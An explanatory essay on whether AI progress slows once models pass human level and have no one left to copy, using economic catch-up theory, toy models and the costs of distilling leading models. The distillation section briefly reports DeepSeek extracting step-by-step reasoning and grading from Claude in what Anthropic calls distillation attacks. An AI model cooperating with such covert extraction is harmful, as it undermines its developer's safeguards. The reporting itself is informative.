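# Does AI Progress Slow Down at Human Level? Catching Up with People Versus Pushing Past Them

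## What does the catch-up argument claim?

The catch-up argument gives a reason to expect progress in artificial intelligence (AI) to slow once systems reach human level. Today's leading systems learned much of what they can do from people, through books, web pages, computer code and the recorded work of experts. This helps explain why they approached human competence so quickly. According to the argument, once a system has overtaken the best people, it has nobody left to copy and must discover new things for itself.

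The catch-up argument concerns the time between two milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work, and a superintelligence is one that is far better than the best humans across nearly all of that work. If AI has advanced quickly because it could copy people, then the speed of progress up to AGI is a poor guide to the speed of progress beyond it. People use "AGI" inconsistently, though. *Superhuman?*, an essay on the site One Useful Thing, calls it an "ill-defined term" with meanings that range from a "superhuman machine god" to a machine that beats people at any task. The definition matters here because a system could come to match capable people mostly by copying them, but could hardly come to beat all of them that way.

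Programming shows the contrast. Suppose a company wants its model to write software as well as good programmers do. It can train the model on the enormous amounts of code that programmers have published and their long discussions of what went wrong in it, and it can pay experts to record themselves at work. It can also have the model rebuild a finished program and check that the copy does the same thing as the original when given the same input. The people who built the original already did the hard part, which was to work out what the program should do and show that it was possible.

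Now suppose the company wants software better than any programmer has written. There is no original to rebuild, so someone, or some AI system, has to decide what "better" means, design an exercise that calls for it, and devise a test of whether an attempt succeeded. Tom Davidson, who studies the possible effects of advanced AI, draws this contrast in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He thinks developers can manage the harder task but expects slower progress on it.

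### How a language model learns from people

A language model is a program that produces text. It contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training consists of adjusting them. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, described the process in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. In the first stage, pre-training, the model receives a few words of a passage and guesses the next word. The training program then adjusts the weights so that the correct word would have been slightly more likely. After a huge number of these adjustments, the developers have what they call a base model. Ord compares this stage to sending a future employee through high school and university.

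Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. Part of it is imitation learning, in which an expert does a task well and the model learns to reproduce what the expert did. The Forethought essay gives examples of how skilled these experts now are. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, and Scale AI, which supplies training data, has moved from crowd workers towards experts with credentials.

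Reinforcement learning, another part of post-training, does not need a person's solution. Developers pick problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks with tests. The model makes many attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares the practice settings, which developers call environments, to videogames. The model acts, collects points according to the outcome, and can replay the game far more often than any human player.

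All three methods use human data, meaning the text, code, recorded games, demonstrations and judgements that people produce and developers train on. Reinforcement learning uses the least, but even there people usually choose the problems and write the tests. When the task is to rebuild an existing program, the whole target is something people made.

### The premises

Laid out step by step, the argument runs as follows:

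1. Current AI systems gain much of their ability by copying people.
2. Copying an ability costs less than discovering it.
3. The stock of things to copy ends near the level of the best humans.
4. So progress slows near that level, unless another source of improvement takes over.

Few people dispute that current systems rely on human data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says past progress relied heavily on internet data and expert demonstrations. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) compares language models with a student who, up to the end of an undergraduate degree, mostly learns from textbooks what others have already collected. A working scientist has to discover things and gather new observations, and the post argues that progress would slow if models had to do the same to get smarter.

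The word "much" in the opening premise allows for other causes. The computing power that developers use for training has also grown fast, doubling about every six months by one estimate cited in the same post, and this growth does not depend on having someone to copy. But researchers often measure progress in AI software by how much less computation a new model needs to reach a given ability, and Davidson finds it quite plausible that a large part of this gain comes from better training data. If so, anyone who extends that trend past human level is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the data will keep improving at the same rate after the human examples run out.

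The premise about cost has a parallel in economics. *Thoughts by a non-economist* describes how countries seem to grow quickly when far from the technological frontier and slow down once they reach it, because advancing the frontier takes new ideas, while catching up takes only copying and adapting. The post discusses whether rich countries might one day meet an "AI frontier economy" and grow towards it as Japan grew after the Second World War, but it does not apply the pattern to training AI models. Its scenario reverses the roles in the catch-up argument, in which AI catches up with people.

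Nobody can record a demonstration of a skill that nobody has, and demonstrations of the highest human skills are also scarce. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for AI companies, and some of its work teaches models to resist hidden malicious instructions. That work needs expert red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and McIntyre told Transformer that the number of top red-teamers to hire is limited. So demonstrations could start to run short while models are still below the best humans.

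The slowdown could also begin somewhat above the best humans. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) sets out a formal model with five ways for an imitator to overtake the people it imitates. In the simplest, people give different answers to the same question and their errors partly cancel, so an AI that reliably gives the average answer does better than a typical individual. "Near the best humans" is therefore a loose description of where copying stops, but the argument requires only that it stop somewhere in that region, at what Davidson calls the "human-quality ceiling".

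### Too little text, or nobody better to copy?

An older worry about AI progress sounds similar but has a different basis. In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner argued on the economics site Econlib that language models face severe diminishing returns to additional text. He suggested that a person who had fully understood ten well-chosen economics books and then read a hundred more would not know ten times as much economics, and probably not even twice as much. He concluded that the advance to a "super general intelligence" might take longer than some of its proponents expected. He was responding to a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes. He acknowledged that AI researchers knew far more about the subject than he did, and that they had told him of other ways to improve models besides adding data.

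The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied under the post that Sumner was right about diminishing returns, but that this settled little. Researchers had measured the effect in detail and used the curves to plan their models. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," Gwern wrote. The important questions were how steeply they diminished and how much additional computation could compensate. Gwern also thought there was much more text than people assumed. Developers reported training on a few million books, while Google Books held closer to a few hundred million books' worth.

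Sumner's argument is about the quantity of data. It would apply to a student who read only introductory textbooks, and it gives no special place to the human level. The catch-up argument is about quality, since even unlimited text by ordinary and excellent authors would give a model no examples of work better than anyone's. New data, such as the newspaper archives that Gwern mentions, is therefore a better reply to Sumner than to the catch-up argument.

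The two problems can overlap, and one source of improvement can make up for the lack of another. According to Davidson, the shortage of good internet text did hold AI back in 2025, compared with a world that had more of it. The overall pace still kept up because developers had turned to reinforcement learning and other new techniques.

### A toy model

A little arithmetic makes the structure of the argument clearer. Let C be a system's ability on some scale and H the level of the best humans. Let k be the share of the remaining gap that copying closes in a year. Finally, let f be the frontier rate: the improvement that a system makes in a year without copying anyone. Then

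yearly gain = k × (H − C) + f

and the copying term, k × (H − C), drops to zero once C passes H.

Suppose k = 0.5, H = 100 and f = 3. These numbers are invented, and only the pattern they produce matters. At C = 40 the gain is 33 points, 30 from copying and 3 from the frontier rate. The gain falls to 13 at C = 80 and to 3 at C = 100. The system was equally slow at discovery throughout, but the gains from copying hid this.

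The outcome depends heavily on f. This table starts a system at C = 40 and follows its yearly gain under four assumptions.

| | f = 0 | f = 3 every year | f starts at 3 and doubles yearly | f rises just enough to replace copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in year 1 | 30 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Gain in year 2 | 15 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 33 |
| Gain in year 3 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 15.8 | 33 |
| Gain in year 4 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 24 | 33 |
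| Gain in year 5 | 1.9 | 3 | 48 | 33 |
| Ability after year 5 | 98 | 105 | 180 | 205 |

With f at zero, the system approaches 100 but never passes it. This version of the catch-up argument treats human level as a hard ceiling, which is false as a general claim. Ord's interview includes the standard counterexample, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and went far beyond human players. A ceiling might still hold in particular kinds of work. Go ends in a win or a loss, so the program gets feedback on every game. Ord contrasts this with writing emails to persuade a regulator, where nobody can send ten thousand versions and see which ones succeed.

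With f above zero, progress slows as copying runs out and then continues. The pace after the slowdown can vary widely, depending on how f changes. If f stays at 3, the system keeps gaining 3 points a year. If f doubles every year, the yearly gain falls for two years and then rises past its earlier peak.

Davidson defends a version of the one-time slowdown with this second kind of ending. He considers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI progress by improving AI software, without much growth in computing hardware. He argues that running out of human examples makes every step harder by roughly the same proportion. If three successive advances would otherwise have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50% penalty makes them take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. In the Forethought essay, he writes that he would be surprised if the slowdowns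 from missing human data more than doubled the time that such an explosion takes.

In the right-hand column, other forces hide the slowdown. The contribution from copying fades as predicted, but f grows enough to make up for it, so the yearly gain stays at 33. Someone can accept every premise of the catch-up argument and still expect this outcome. On that view, data for getting past the best humans will cost more than data for catching up with them, but AI will by then be speeding up the growth of both data and computing power, and the two effects will roughly offset each other.

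This version is hard to test, because it compares the actual pace with the pace in a world where copying had never run out. The best place to look for evidence is in costs. In the toy model, f has to rise elevenfold, from 3 to 33, to keep the gain steady, and somebody has to pay for that increase. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen sharply over two years to billions of dollars annually. That rise is consistent with each step now taking more effort, but also with companies buying more data because it pays better.

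### The dispute is about f

Two people who agree on k and H can still make forecasts that differ by decades. In the toy model, going from 100 to 200 takes 33 years if f stays at 3, but less than three years if f doubles every year, as in the third column. Most of the disagreement about the catch-up argument is about how large f is and how fast it can grow.

Those who expect a large f point to sources of improvement that do not depend on human examples. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) names simulation, reinforcement learning and interaction among many AI systems as ways of getting data that developers could expand rapidly by adding computing power. It also suggests that a model serving millions of users could use extra computation to produce its best work, which might then supply training data slightly beyond what the model could do unaided. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers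 in reinforcement learning, go further and expect learning from experience to overtake learning from human data. If AI systems do AI research themselves, increases in f could also lead to further increases.

The doubters think f depends on things that nobody can speed up. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance group GovAI, told Transformer that AI research consists of many skills that take real-world experience to learn, and that much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Collecting it would take months, the first attempt would probably fail, and small delays like these could lengthen the process by several years. Computing power may also be a limit. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the scarce evidence suggests that software alone could not drive an explosion if the necessary experiments grow in step with the largest training runs.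 It is unknown whether they do.

Trends from the catch-up years cannot show whether progress will slow at human level. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI models complete half the time, where length is the time a task takes a person. *Thoughts by a non-economist* reports that this length had been doubling about every seven months, and possibly every three months among models released after 2024, and rightly observes that no slowdown had appeared. But GPT-5, the leading model at the time, could complete tasks of a little over two hours, which is well within the range of what programmers do every day. Models could still learn such tasks by copying people, so even a firm believer in the catch-up argument would have predicted fast progress.

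Measurement also becomes a problem near the top of the human range. The same post suggests that, past a certain point, it may no longer make sense to measure AI by how long a task takes people. Many other tests have a similar limit. If people wrote the questions and the answer key, no system can get more than a perfect score, so scores flatten near human level even if the system is still improving.

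## How much cheaper and faster is copying than inventing for firms and nations?

The catch-up argument depends on how much less copying costs than discovery. Running out of human examples would change little if copying a skill cost nearly as much as working it out from scratch, but progress could become very slow if copying cost a hundredth as much. Economists have measured the difference for new products, and for decades they have tested whether poor countries grow faster because they can borrow what rich countries know.

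### What firms pay to copy a product

In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield describes the first study to measure the cost of imitation, which he and his co-workers published in 1981. They chose 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States, picking both firms and products more or less at random. They counted everything a rival had to spend to bring out its own legal version, including research, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment, the start of manufacturing and marketing, and inventing around any patent on the original. They measured imitation time from the start of the rival's research to the day its product went on sale. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firms gave detailed estimates.

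On average, copying cost about 65% as much as innovating and took about 70% as long, so a product that took a year to copy would have taken about 17 months to invent. If AI slowed by no more than that after running out of human examples to learn from, the slowdown would be mild.

The cost of copying varied widely between products. For about half of them, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. For about one in seven, copying was no cheaper than inventing, even though the rivals were not making something better than the original. Often the innovator knew more because its staff had long experience of developing and producing related things. Patents do not reveal this know-how, and a rival may need years to acquire it.

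Patents hindered copying less than people tend to think. Rivals had imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years of launch. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying by a median of 11%. The figure for drugs was higher, about 30%, because without a patent a rival could often work out a new drug's composition quickly and cheaply and start making it. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying easier, since the application would have disclosed what the firm was keeping secret.

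So copying works well when people can learn how to make a product by examining it, and badly when that knowledge stays in the heads of its makers. The same distinction applies to AI training. A published proof or a working program is like the drug, because it contains everything needed to reproduce it. An experienced engineer's sense of which design will cause trouble in three years is closer to know-how, and much of it is never written down.

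The 65% figure probably overstates the cost of copying knowledge alone, for two reasons. First, it includes factories and marketing, which a copier has to pay for just as an inventor does. As a made-up example, suppose an innovator spends 100, split evenly between research and plant and marketing, and a copier spends 65. If the copier pays the same 50 for plant and marketing, it spends only 15 on research, which is 30% of the innovator's research bill. Second, the sample consists of products that reached the market, so the innovators' recorded costs probably leave out most of their failed projects, which an imitator can avoid by waiting to see which ideas work. A language model that reads about a discovery has an even greater advantage than Mansfield's imitators, because it has no factory to build and the text costs almost nothing. The gap between copying and discovering could therefore be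 much wider for AI than for firms, and the slowdown correspondingly larger.

### Copying takes research too

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) offer an explanation for why Mansfield's imitators still had to do research. They use the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it commercially, and they argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows about the subject. Earlier studies had found that companies with their own research and development (R&D) made better use of other people's findings. Similarly, students who learned the programming language LISP after Pascal did much better than students who began with LISP, partly because they already understood what programming concepts were for.

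Part of what looks like spending on invention is therefore spending on learning to copy. *Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) showed that this can overturn the standard prediction that firms do less research when rivals can easily pick up the results. If a firm needs to do its own research to learn from others, more outside knowledge can give it a reason to do more research.

The 1990 paper also bears on the toy model of AI progress, which treated the rate of copying and the frontier rate as separate numbers. Cohen and Levinthal draw on psychology to argue that learning what others know and solving new problems develop in such similar ways that there is little reason to distinguish them. Both depend on a store of related knowledge and on long practice with earlier problems. If that holds for AI, a system that reaches expert level by copying also gets better at discovery along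 the way, so its frontier rate would be higher than when it started and the slowdown would be milder. However, the evidence concerns human minds. A person cannot absorb calculus without solving problems, whereas a model can become good at predicting a calculus textbook with much less of that practice. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is arguably closer to the kind of learning Cohen and Levinthal describe.

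### A country behind the frontier

In the 1950s the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who studied the industrialisation of Europe, argued that countries that industrialised late had "advantages of backwardness". They could adopt machines and methods that others had spent decades developing, skip some of the stages in between, and so grow in faster spurts than the pioneers had. Gerschenkron did not think this happened automatically, because latecomers lacked things that Britain had started with, such as plentiful private capital. He thought the successful ones had found substitutes, including the big investment banks in Germany and the state in Russia.

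Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, turned a version of the idea into an equation. Let T be the level of technology that a country would have if every known technique spread instantly, and let A be the level it actually uses. Then

growth rate of A = φ × (T − A) / A

where φ (the Greek letter phi) measures how fast the country takes up what is already known. Nelson and Phelps assumed that φ rises with education. They had American farming in mind, where better educated farmers adopted new techniques earlier because they could judge from journals and official advice which ones were worth trying. Less educated farmers waited until they saw the technique work for somebody else.

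If φ = 0.025 and T grows by 2% a year, a country at 20% of the frontier has a gap four times its own level, so it grows by 0.025 × 4, or 10% a year. At 50% of the frontier, the gap equals its own level and it grows by 2.5%, only slightly faster than the frontier. At about 56%, its growth falls to 2%, the same as the frontier's, and it stays at that share. The table follows a country that starts at 20%.

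| Years since the start | Level as a share of the frontier | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 33% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 41% | 3.6% |
| 30 | 46% | 2.9% |
| 40 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 52% | 2.3% |

Most of the slowdown comes early. Growth halves in the first ten years, while the country is still at only a third of the frontier level, and does not drop suddenly as the country nears its final position.

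In the long run, the gap, measured as a share of the follower's own level, settles at the frontier's growth rate divided by φ, here 0.02 / 0.025 = 0.8. Doubling φ to 0.05 halves that gap and brings the country to about 71% of the frontier, but its long-run growth is still 2%. Better education therefore moves a country closer to the frontier and gets it to its long-run position sooner, but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. However large φ is, an economy that only copies can't overtake the stock of knowledge it copies from, because the right-hand side is zero when A = T.

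Nelson and Phelps also offered a cruder version, in which a country simply uses the frontier technology of some number of years ago and education shortens the delay. The two versions give the same result in the long run. If the frontier grows at 2% a year, a country that settles at 56% of the frontier level is using technology about 29 years old.

Neither version includes the cost of copying, which *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995) adds. In its model, the leading economies make the discoveries that drive world growth in the long run, and followers gain on them because copying is cheaper than innovation "over some range". As a follower works through the leaders' inventions, the remaining ones become more expensive to copy, and its growth slows. This is a separate cause from the one in the Nelson–Phelps equation, where growth slows because less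 is left to copy, and a real country could face both.

If copying is cheaper than inventing only "over some range" and gets steadily more expensive, it can come to cost as much as inventing while plenty remains uncopied. Copying already cost that much for one in seven of Mansfield's products. A sensible follower would then begin to invent before it had copied everything. AI developers seem to have done something similar around 2025, when by Davidson's account they turned to reinforcement learning as good internet text ran short, although models had not yet matched the best people in most fields. If so, the change from copying to discovery is spread over years.

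### Have poor countries caught up?

For a long time, poor countries mostly did not catch up with rich ones. Between 1870 and 1990, the ratio of income per person in the richest countries to that in the poorest grew fivefold, and studies in the 1990s found no general tendency for poor countries to grow faster than rich ones. Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, note that this was a serious problem for any theory in which copying technology is easier than developing it.

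They then added 25 years of data and found that the pattern had changed. From 1985 to 1995 incomes were diverging by 0.5% a year, and from 2005 to 2015 they were converging by 0.7% a year. At that rate, an income gap takes about a century to halve. Poor countries were catching up faster, but rich countries had also slowed down. The richest quarter of countries grew fastest in the 1980s and has grown slowest since.

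Economists had earlier found *conditional* convergence, meaning that poor countries catch up with rich ones that have similar investment, schooling and institutions, closing about 2% of the gap each year. Kremer and colleagues think this held all along. In their view, poor countries' schooling, policies and institutions have since become more like those of rich countries, and differences in institutions now predict growth less well, so convergence appears even without adjusting for such differences. They stress that they are describing patterns, not proving causes, and that the recent convergence could be temporary.

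Acemoglu and Molina (2021), however, reanalysed the data in *Comment on "Converging to Convergence"* and found no major shift in convergence and no weakening of the link between institutions and growth. They argue that the original result depends on leaving out country fixed effects, which are statistical terms that allow each country to grow persistently faster or slower for reasons not recorded in the data. Kremer and colleagues anticipated this objection and argue that these terms absorb the differences between countries that a test of convergence should examine. The two sides disagree about method, but both give a large role to a country's characteristics, and neither thinks that being poor is enough to produce fast growth.

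Copying may not be the only reason incomes converge. *Convergence from Above* (Imam, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimates that close to a third of the convergence between 1960 and 2019 came from compression near the top, where some economies sank towards lower long-run paths. Imam's clearest case of a rich country losing momentum is Japan. After one of the most successful catch-up episodes in modern history, its growth slowed sharply in the early 1990s and never recovered.

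Japan's growth probably slowed partly because the country ran out of things to copy, but economists whom Imam cites connect the slowdown to an ageing population, weak investment and fading dynamism. In the Nelson–Phelps equation, a follower approaching its resting point from below never grows more slowly than the frontier, so the relative decline Imam describes must have some other cause. Japan therefore shows that a fast follower can slow down a lot, but not how much of the slowdown came from the end of copying.

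A second IMF paper helps explain why so many countries never had a boom like Japan's. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) sorts countries into four groups by their position in 1975 and calculates how long a country takes, on average, to leave the bottom group. This takes 16 years for the amount of capital, 32 for schooling and skills, and 44 for productivity, meaning how much output a country gets from its capital and labour. Countries below the median in schooling and skills take 79 years to leave the lowest productivity group, compared with 28 for countries above it. This fits Nelson and Phelps's idea that education governs the speed of copying, although Imam and Temple warn that their results do not establish cause. Measured schooling may stand in for good management, working infrastructure and much else.

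Buying a machine is easier than putting it to use. Imam and Temple give the example of early tractors in sub-Saharan Africa, many of which stood idle for lack of credit, fuel and repair shops. They contrast these with mobile phones, which spread quickly among fishermen in Kerala, India, because the fishermen already had boats and markets and lacked only a way to compare prices before landing their catch. They conclude that the advantage of backwardness is conditional, because a country that is further behind has more to imitate but no greater ability to imitate it.

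### What it takes to move the frontier

Evidence suggests that new ideas that advance the frontier now take more research effort to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Across the industries, products and firms it examined, the number of researchers rose substantially while their productivity fell sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Sustaining that doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

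Keeping the frontier moving at the steady 2% in the worked example above may thus take ever more researchers, and if their number stopped growing, the frontier would slow.

The chip figures also show roughly how fast the difficulty rises. At one doubling every two years or so, the period contains about twenty doublings, so an eighteenfold increase in researchers means that each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the one before. If the difficulty depends only on how many doublings have already happened, the time between doublings settles at however long the research workforce takes to grow by 15%. That is two years if the workforce grows by 7% a year, and one year if it grows by 15%. Under this assumption, harder ideas do not by themselves stop progress, and the pace depends on how quickly research effort grows.

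Not everyone accepts that ideas are the problem. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that American firms' patents per unit of R&D have been rising, while the growth that firms achieve after allowing for their patents has declined. The 2025 version, which follows the patents of all US firms over 46 years, also finds little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms can patent smaller steps, but the result suggests that some of the trouble lies in turning ideas into sales.

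The dispute matters for anyone who hopes that AI will do the work of many researchers. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, growth needs more and better researchers. If Fort and colleagues are right, the constraint may be somewhere else, and extra researchers would do less for the economy. The Bloom picture seems the better guide to progress in AI itself, because AI ability resembles chip density more than company sales. An improvement in a model counts as soon as it works, even if no firm has made money from it.

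### Where AI differs from a country

An AI system learning from people has some advantages over other followers. It can absorb a textbook without roads, repair shops or a literate population. It does need computing power, which developers have been buying in large amounts. In Nelson and Phelps's terms, its φ is large. Other differences, however, change what the comparison predicts.

Nelson and Phelps define the frontier, T, as the level that practice would reach if all known techniques spread at once, so no actual country has to be there. By the same definition, the frontier for an AI that copies people is everything that people collectively know how to do, which is more than any one of them can do. A doctor who reads medicine for forty years will never have time to master contract law and compiler design too, but a model trained on the literature of all three can come close to good practice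 in each. The result that copying alone never overtakes the frontier therefore applies to the sum of human knowledge, and a pure copier can still pass every individual person in breadth. Averaging out individual errors gives it a further edge over most of the people it learned from, and is the simplest route in the formal model of imitators who beat their teachers.

Combining fields may take copying further. Cohen and Levinthal argue that people with different backgrounds can together make connections that none of them could make alone, provided they share enough knowledge to communicate. A single model has all those backgrounds at once, so it avoids the communication problem. But breadth helps less within a narrow speciality, where people collectively know little more than the best specialists do. Copying there still stops producing gains close to the top of the human range.

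Research effort is also growing far faster in AI than it did in the chip industry. If computing power for training doubles about every six months, as estimated, it grows eighteenfold in a little over two years, while the number of chip researchers took about four decades to grow that much. The chip industry's arithmetic can't be carried over unchanged, which would imply doublings a few weeks apart, because computing power is only one ingredient of research, experiments may need to grow along with the training runs, and there is no reason AI software should get harder to improve at the same rate as chips. But faster growth in research effort should still mean faster progress. Economies at the frontier grow at only 2% partly because their research effort can grow only as fast as they can train and pay people, and an AI developer is less restricted as long as the money and chips keep coming.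 By the same reasoning, progress at the frontier should slow when growth in computing power does.

The last difference makes the end of copying more abrupt for AI than for countries. A country that catches up keeps growing because the leaders go on inventing things to copy. In the worked example, its growth falls from 10% to 2% and stays there. Human abilities improve much more slowly than AI has. Suppose the human frontier also moves at 2% a year, and the AI has a φ of 0.5, the copying rate from the toy model. Starting at 20% of the frontier, the AI improves at a rate of 200% a year. Five years later it is at about 90% and improving by about 5% a year. It settles at 96%, much closer to the frontier than the country got, but its growth rate falls a hundredfold instead of fivefold. Once a model has passed the best people, only rival companies with weaker models still have something to copy.

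## How much cheaper is it to copy a leading AI model than to build it first?

Researchers can roughly measure how much computing power copying saves, because companies with weaker models copy from stronger ones and outsiders can estimate how much computing power went into each model. Most of the evidence concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored almost as well across a broad set of tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much computation as training GPT-5.

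### How one model learns from another

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Developers do this in several ways, which require different things from the teacher.

The original method copies the teacher's probabilities. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose a passage ends "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 2%, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The training program shows the student the same passage and adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student learns both the right answer and which wrong answers are most plausible. But the student's developer needs the full list of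 probabilities, which usually means running the teacher on its own computers. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet typically send back the text and at most a few probabilities.

Training on a model's written answers requires only an account with access to that model. The follower sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to reproduce the replies, as it would with examples written by people. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that this isn't strictly distillation, although most people now call it that. The replies may leave out the reasoning behind them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek dealt with this by giving Anthropic's model, Claude, a completed answer and asking it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to it.

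A follower can also train the student by reinforcement learning, with the teacher's scores as the reward. The student attempts a task, and the teacher scores each attempt against a list of criteria. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude in this way too. Because the student learns from scores instead of copying the teacher's text, it could in principle learn to write better answers than the teacher does, as long as the teacher can reliably tell a better answer from a worse one.

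### Why a follower pays less

Distillation accounts for only part of the saving. A follower can also skip failed experiments, use methods that others have published, and buy better chips than the leader had.

A follower that trains on a leading model's outputs, a method called distillation, doesn't have to collect that data or pay experts to write it. How much distillation saves is uncertain. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. From such cases, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computation needed several-fold. It doubts that the saving reaches tenfold, which is roughly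 the gap in computing power between many followers and the leaders.

Skipping experiments could save more. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that 9.6% of this went to the final training of released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released. A follower that somehow knew the whole recipe in advance could skip most of this and spend about a tenth as much as the leader.

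Real followers don't come close to that. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public, and Denain and Wu estimate that final training took 22.6% of MiniMax's research computing and 12.3% of Z.ai's. Leaving out MiniMax's Hailuo video models lowers its share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Both companies spent most of their research computing on other work, which suggests that copying takes research in AI too, as Cohen and Levinthal found for other industries. But estimates for three companies, with wide margins of error, are not much evidence.

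Published methods help followers, and so does knowing that something is possible. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew the broad design but few of the details built RoseTTAFold within seven months. It scored about 80% on a standard measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and used perhaps half the computation. Several companies also released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. But leaders also read what followers publish and hire their researchers, so shared methods lower everyone's costs without necessarily narrowing the gap.

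### What a follower gains just by waiting

Even a company that copies nothing can build a model more cheaply as hardware improves and better algorithms become common knowledge. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by the MIT researchers Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, examines how far these improvements alone could take a developer with a small budget. A summary of the work, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), describes two developers that each start with $1,000 for training. One raises its budget 3.6-fold every year, and the other never spends more than $1,000.

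The analysis measures a model by its loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts text. Loss falls with computation roughly as

loss = L + A × C^(−a)

where C is the effective computation used in training, L is a floor that no amount of computation can remove, and A and a are constants. Each further reduction in loss therefore takes more computation than the one before.

Chips double in power about every two years, and better algorithms double the effective computation about every eight months. Together, these let the fixed budget buy about four times as much effective computation each year as the year before. The growing budget, which also rises 3.6-fold each year, buys about 14.4 times as much. If a = 0.15, a made-up but plausible value, the gap is widest after about three and a half years, when the fixed-budget model has 49% of the removable loss left and the growing-budget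 model has 26%. After ten years they have 12.5% and 2% left. The gap is then less than half its maximum, although the growing budget has reached about $366 million and the fixed budget is still $1,000.

The result applies to predicting a fixed kind of text, and the reason for it is close to the catch-up argument. Both models approach the same minimum prediction error, which depends on how predictable people's writing is, and the better-funded model slows down first because it gets near that minimum first. The researchers are unsure whether their result would hold for models trained on synthetic data or on data chosen in response to what the model has learned, which might take AI beyond imitating people. They also mention competitive games, where a small advantage can decide the outcome and a rival with fast-growing computing power might keep pulling ahead.

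### How fast the cost of a given level falls

Researchers disagree widely about how quickly these savings add up. Anson Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level had fallen about 3-fold each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) estimated a 16- to 60-fold fall each year from 2023 to 2025. Its author is on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

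The two studies measured different things. Ho and co-authors covered only pre-training, from 2012 to 2023. According to *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, they used scores on two standard collections of text and found that the computation needed to reach a given score halved every eight to nine months. Their estimate leaves out everything developers do after pre-training, including most distillation and reinforcement learning.

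The MIRI study used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar skills. For each of thirteen scores on the index, the author listed the models that had set a new record for reaching that score with the least training computation, and fitted a line through those records. On the median line, the computation needed fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores with better data came to 57-fold, which the author rounded to 60.

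The difference becomes very large within two years. The table shows what each rate implies for a model that cost $100 million to train, ignoring changes in chip prices.

| Yearly fall in computation | Fall after two years | Cost of the same level after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9× | $11 million | 25 months |
| 16× | 256× | $390,000 | 10 months |
| 60× | 3,600× | $28,000 | 7 months |

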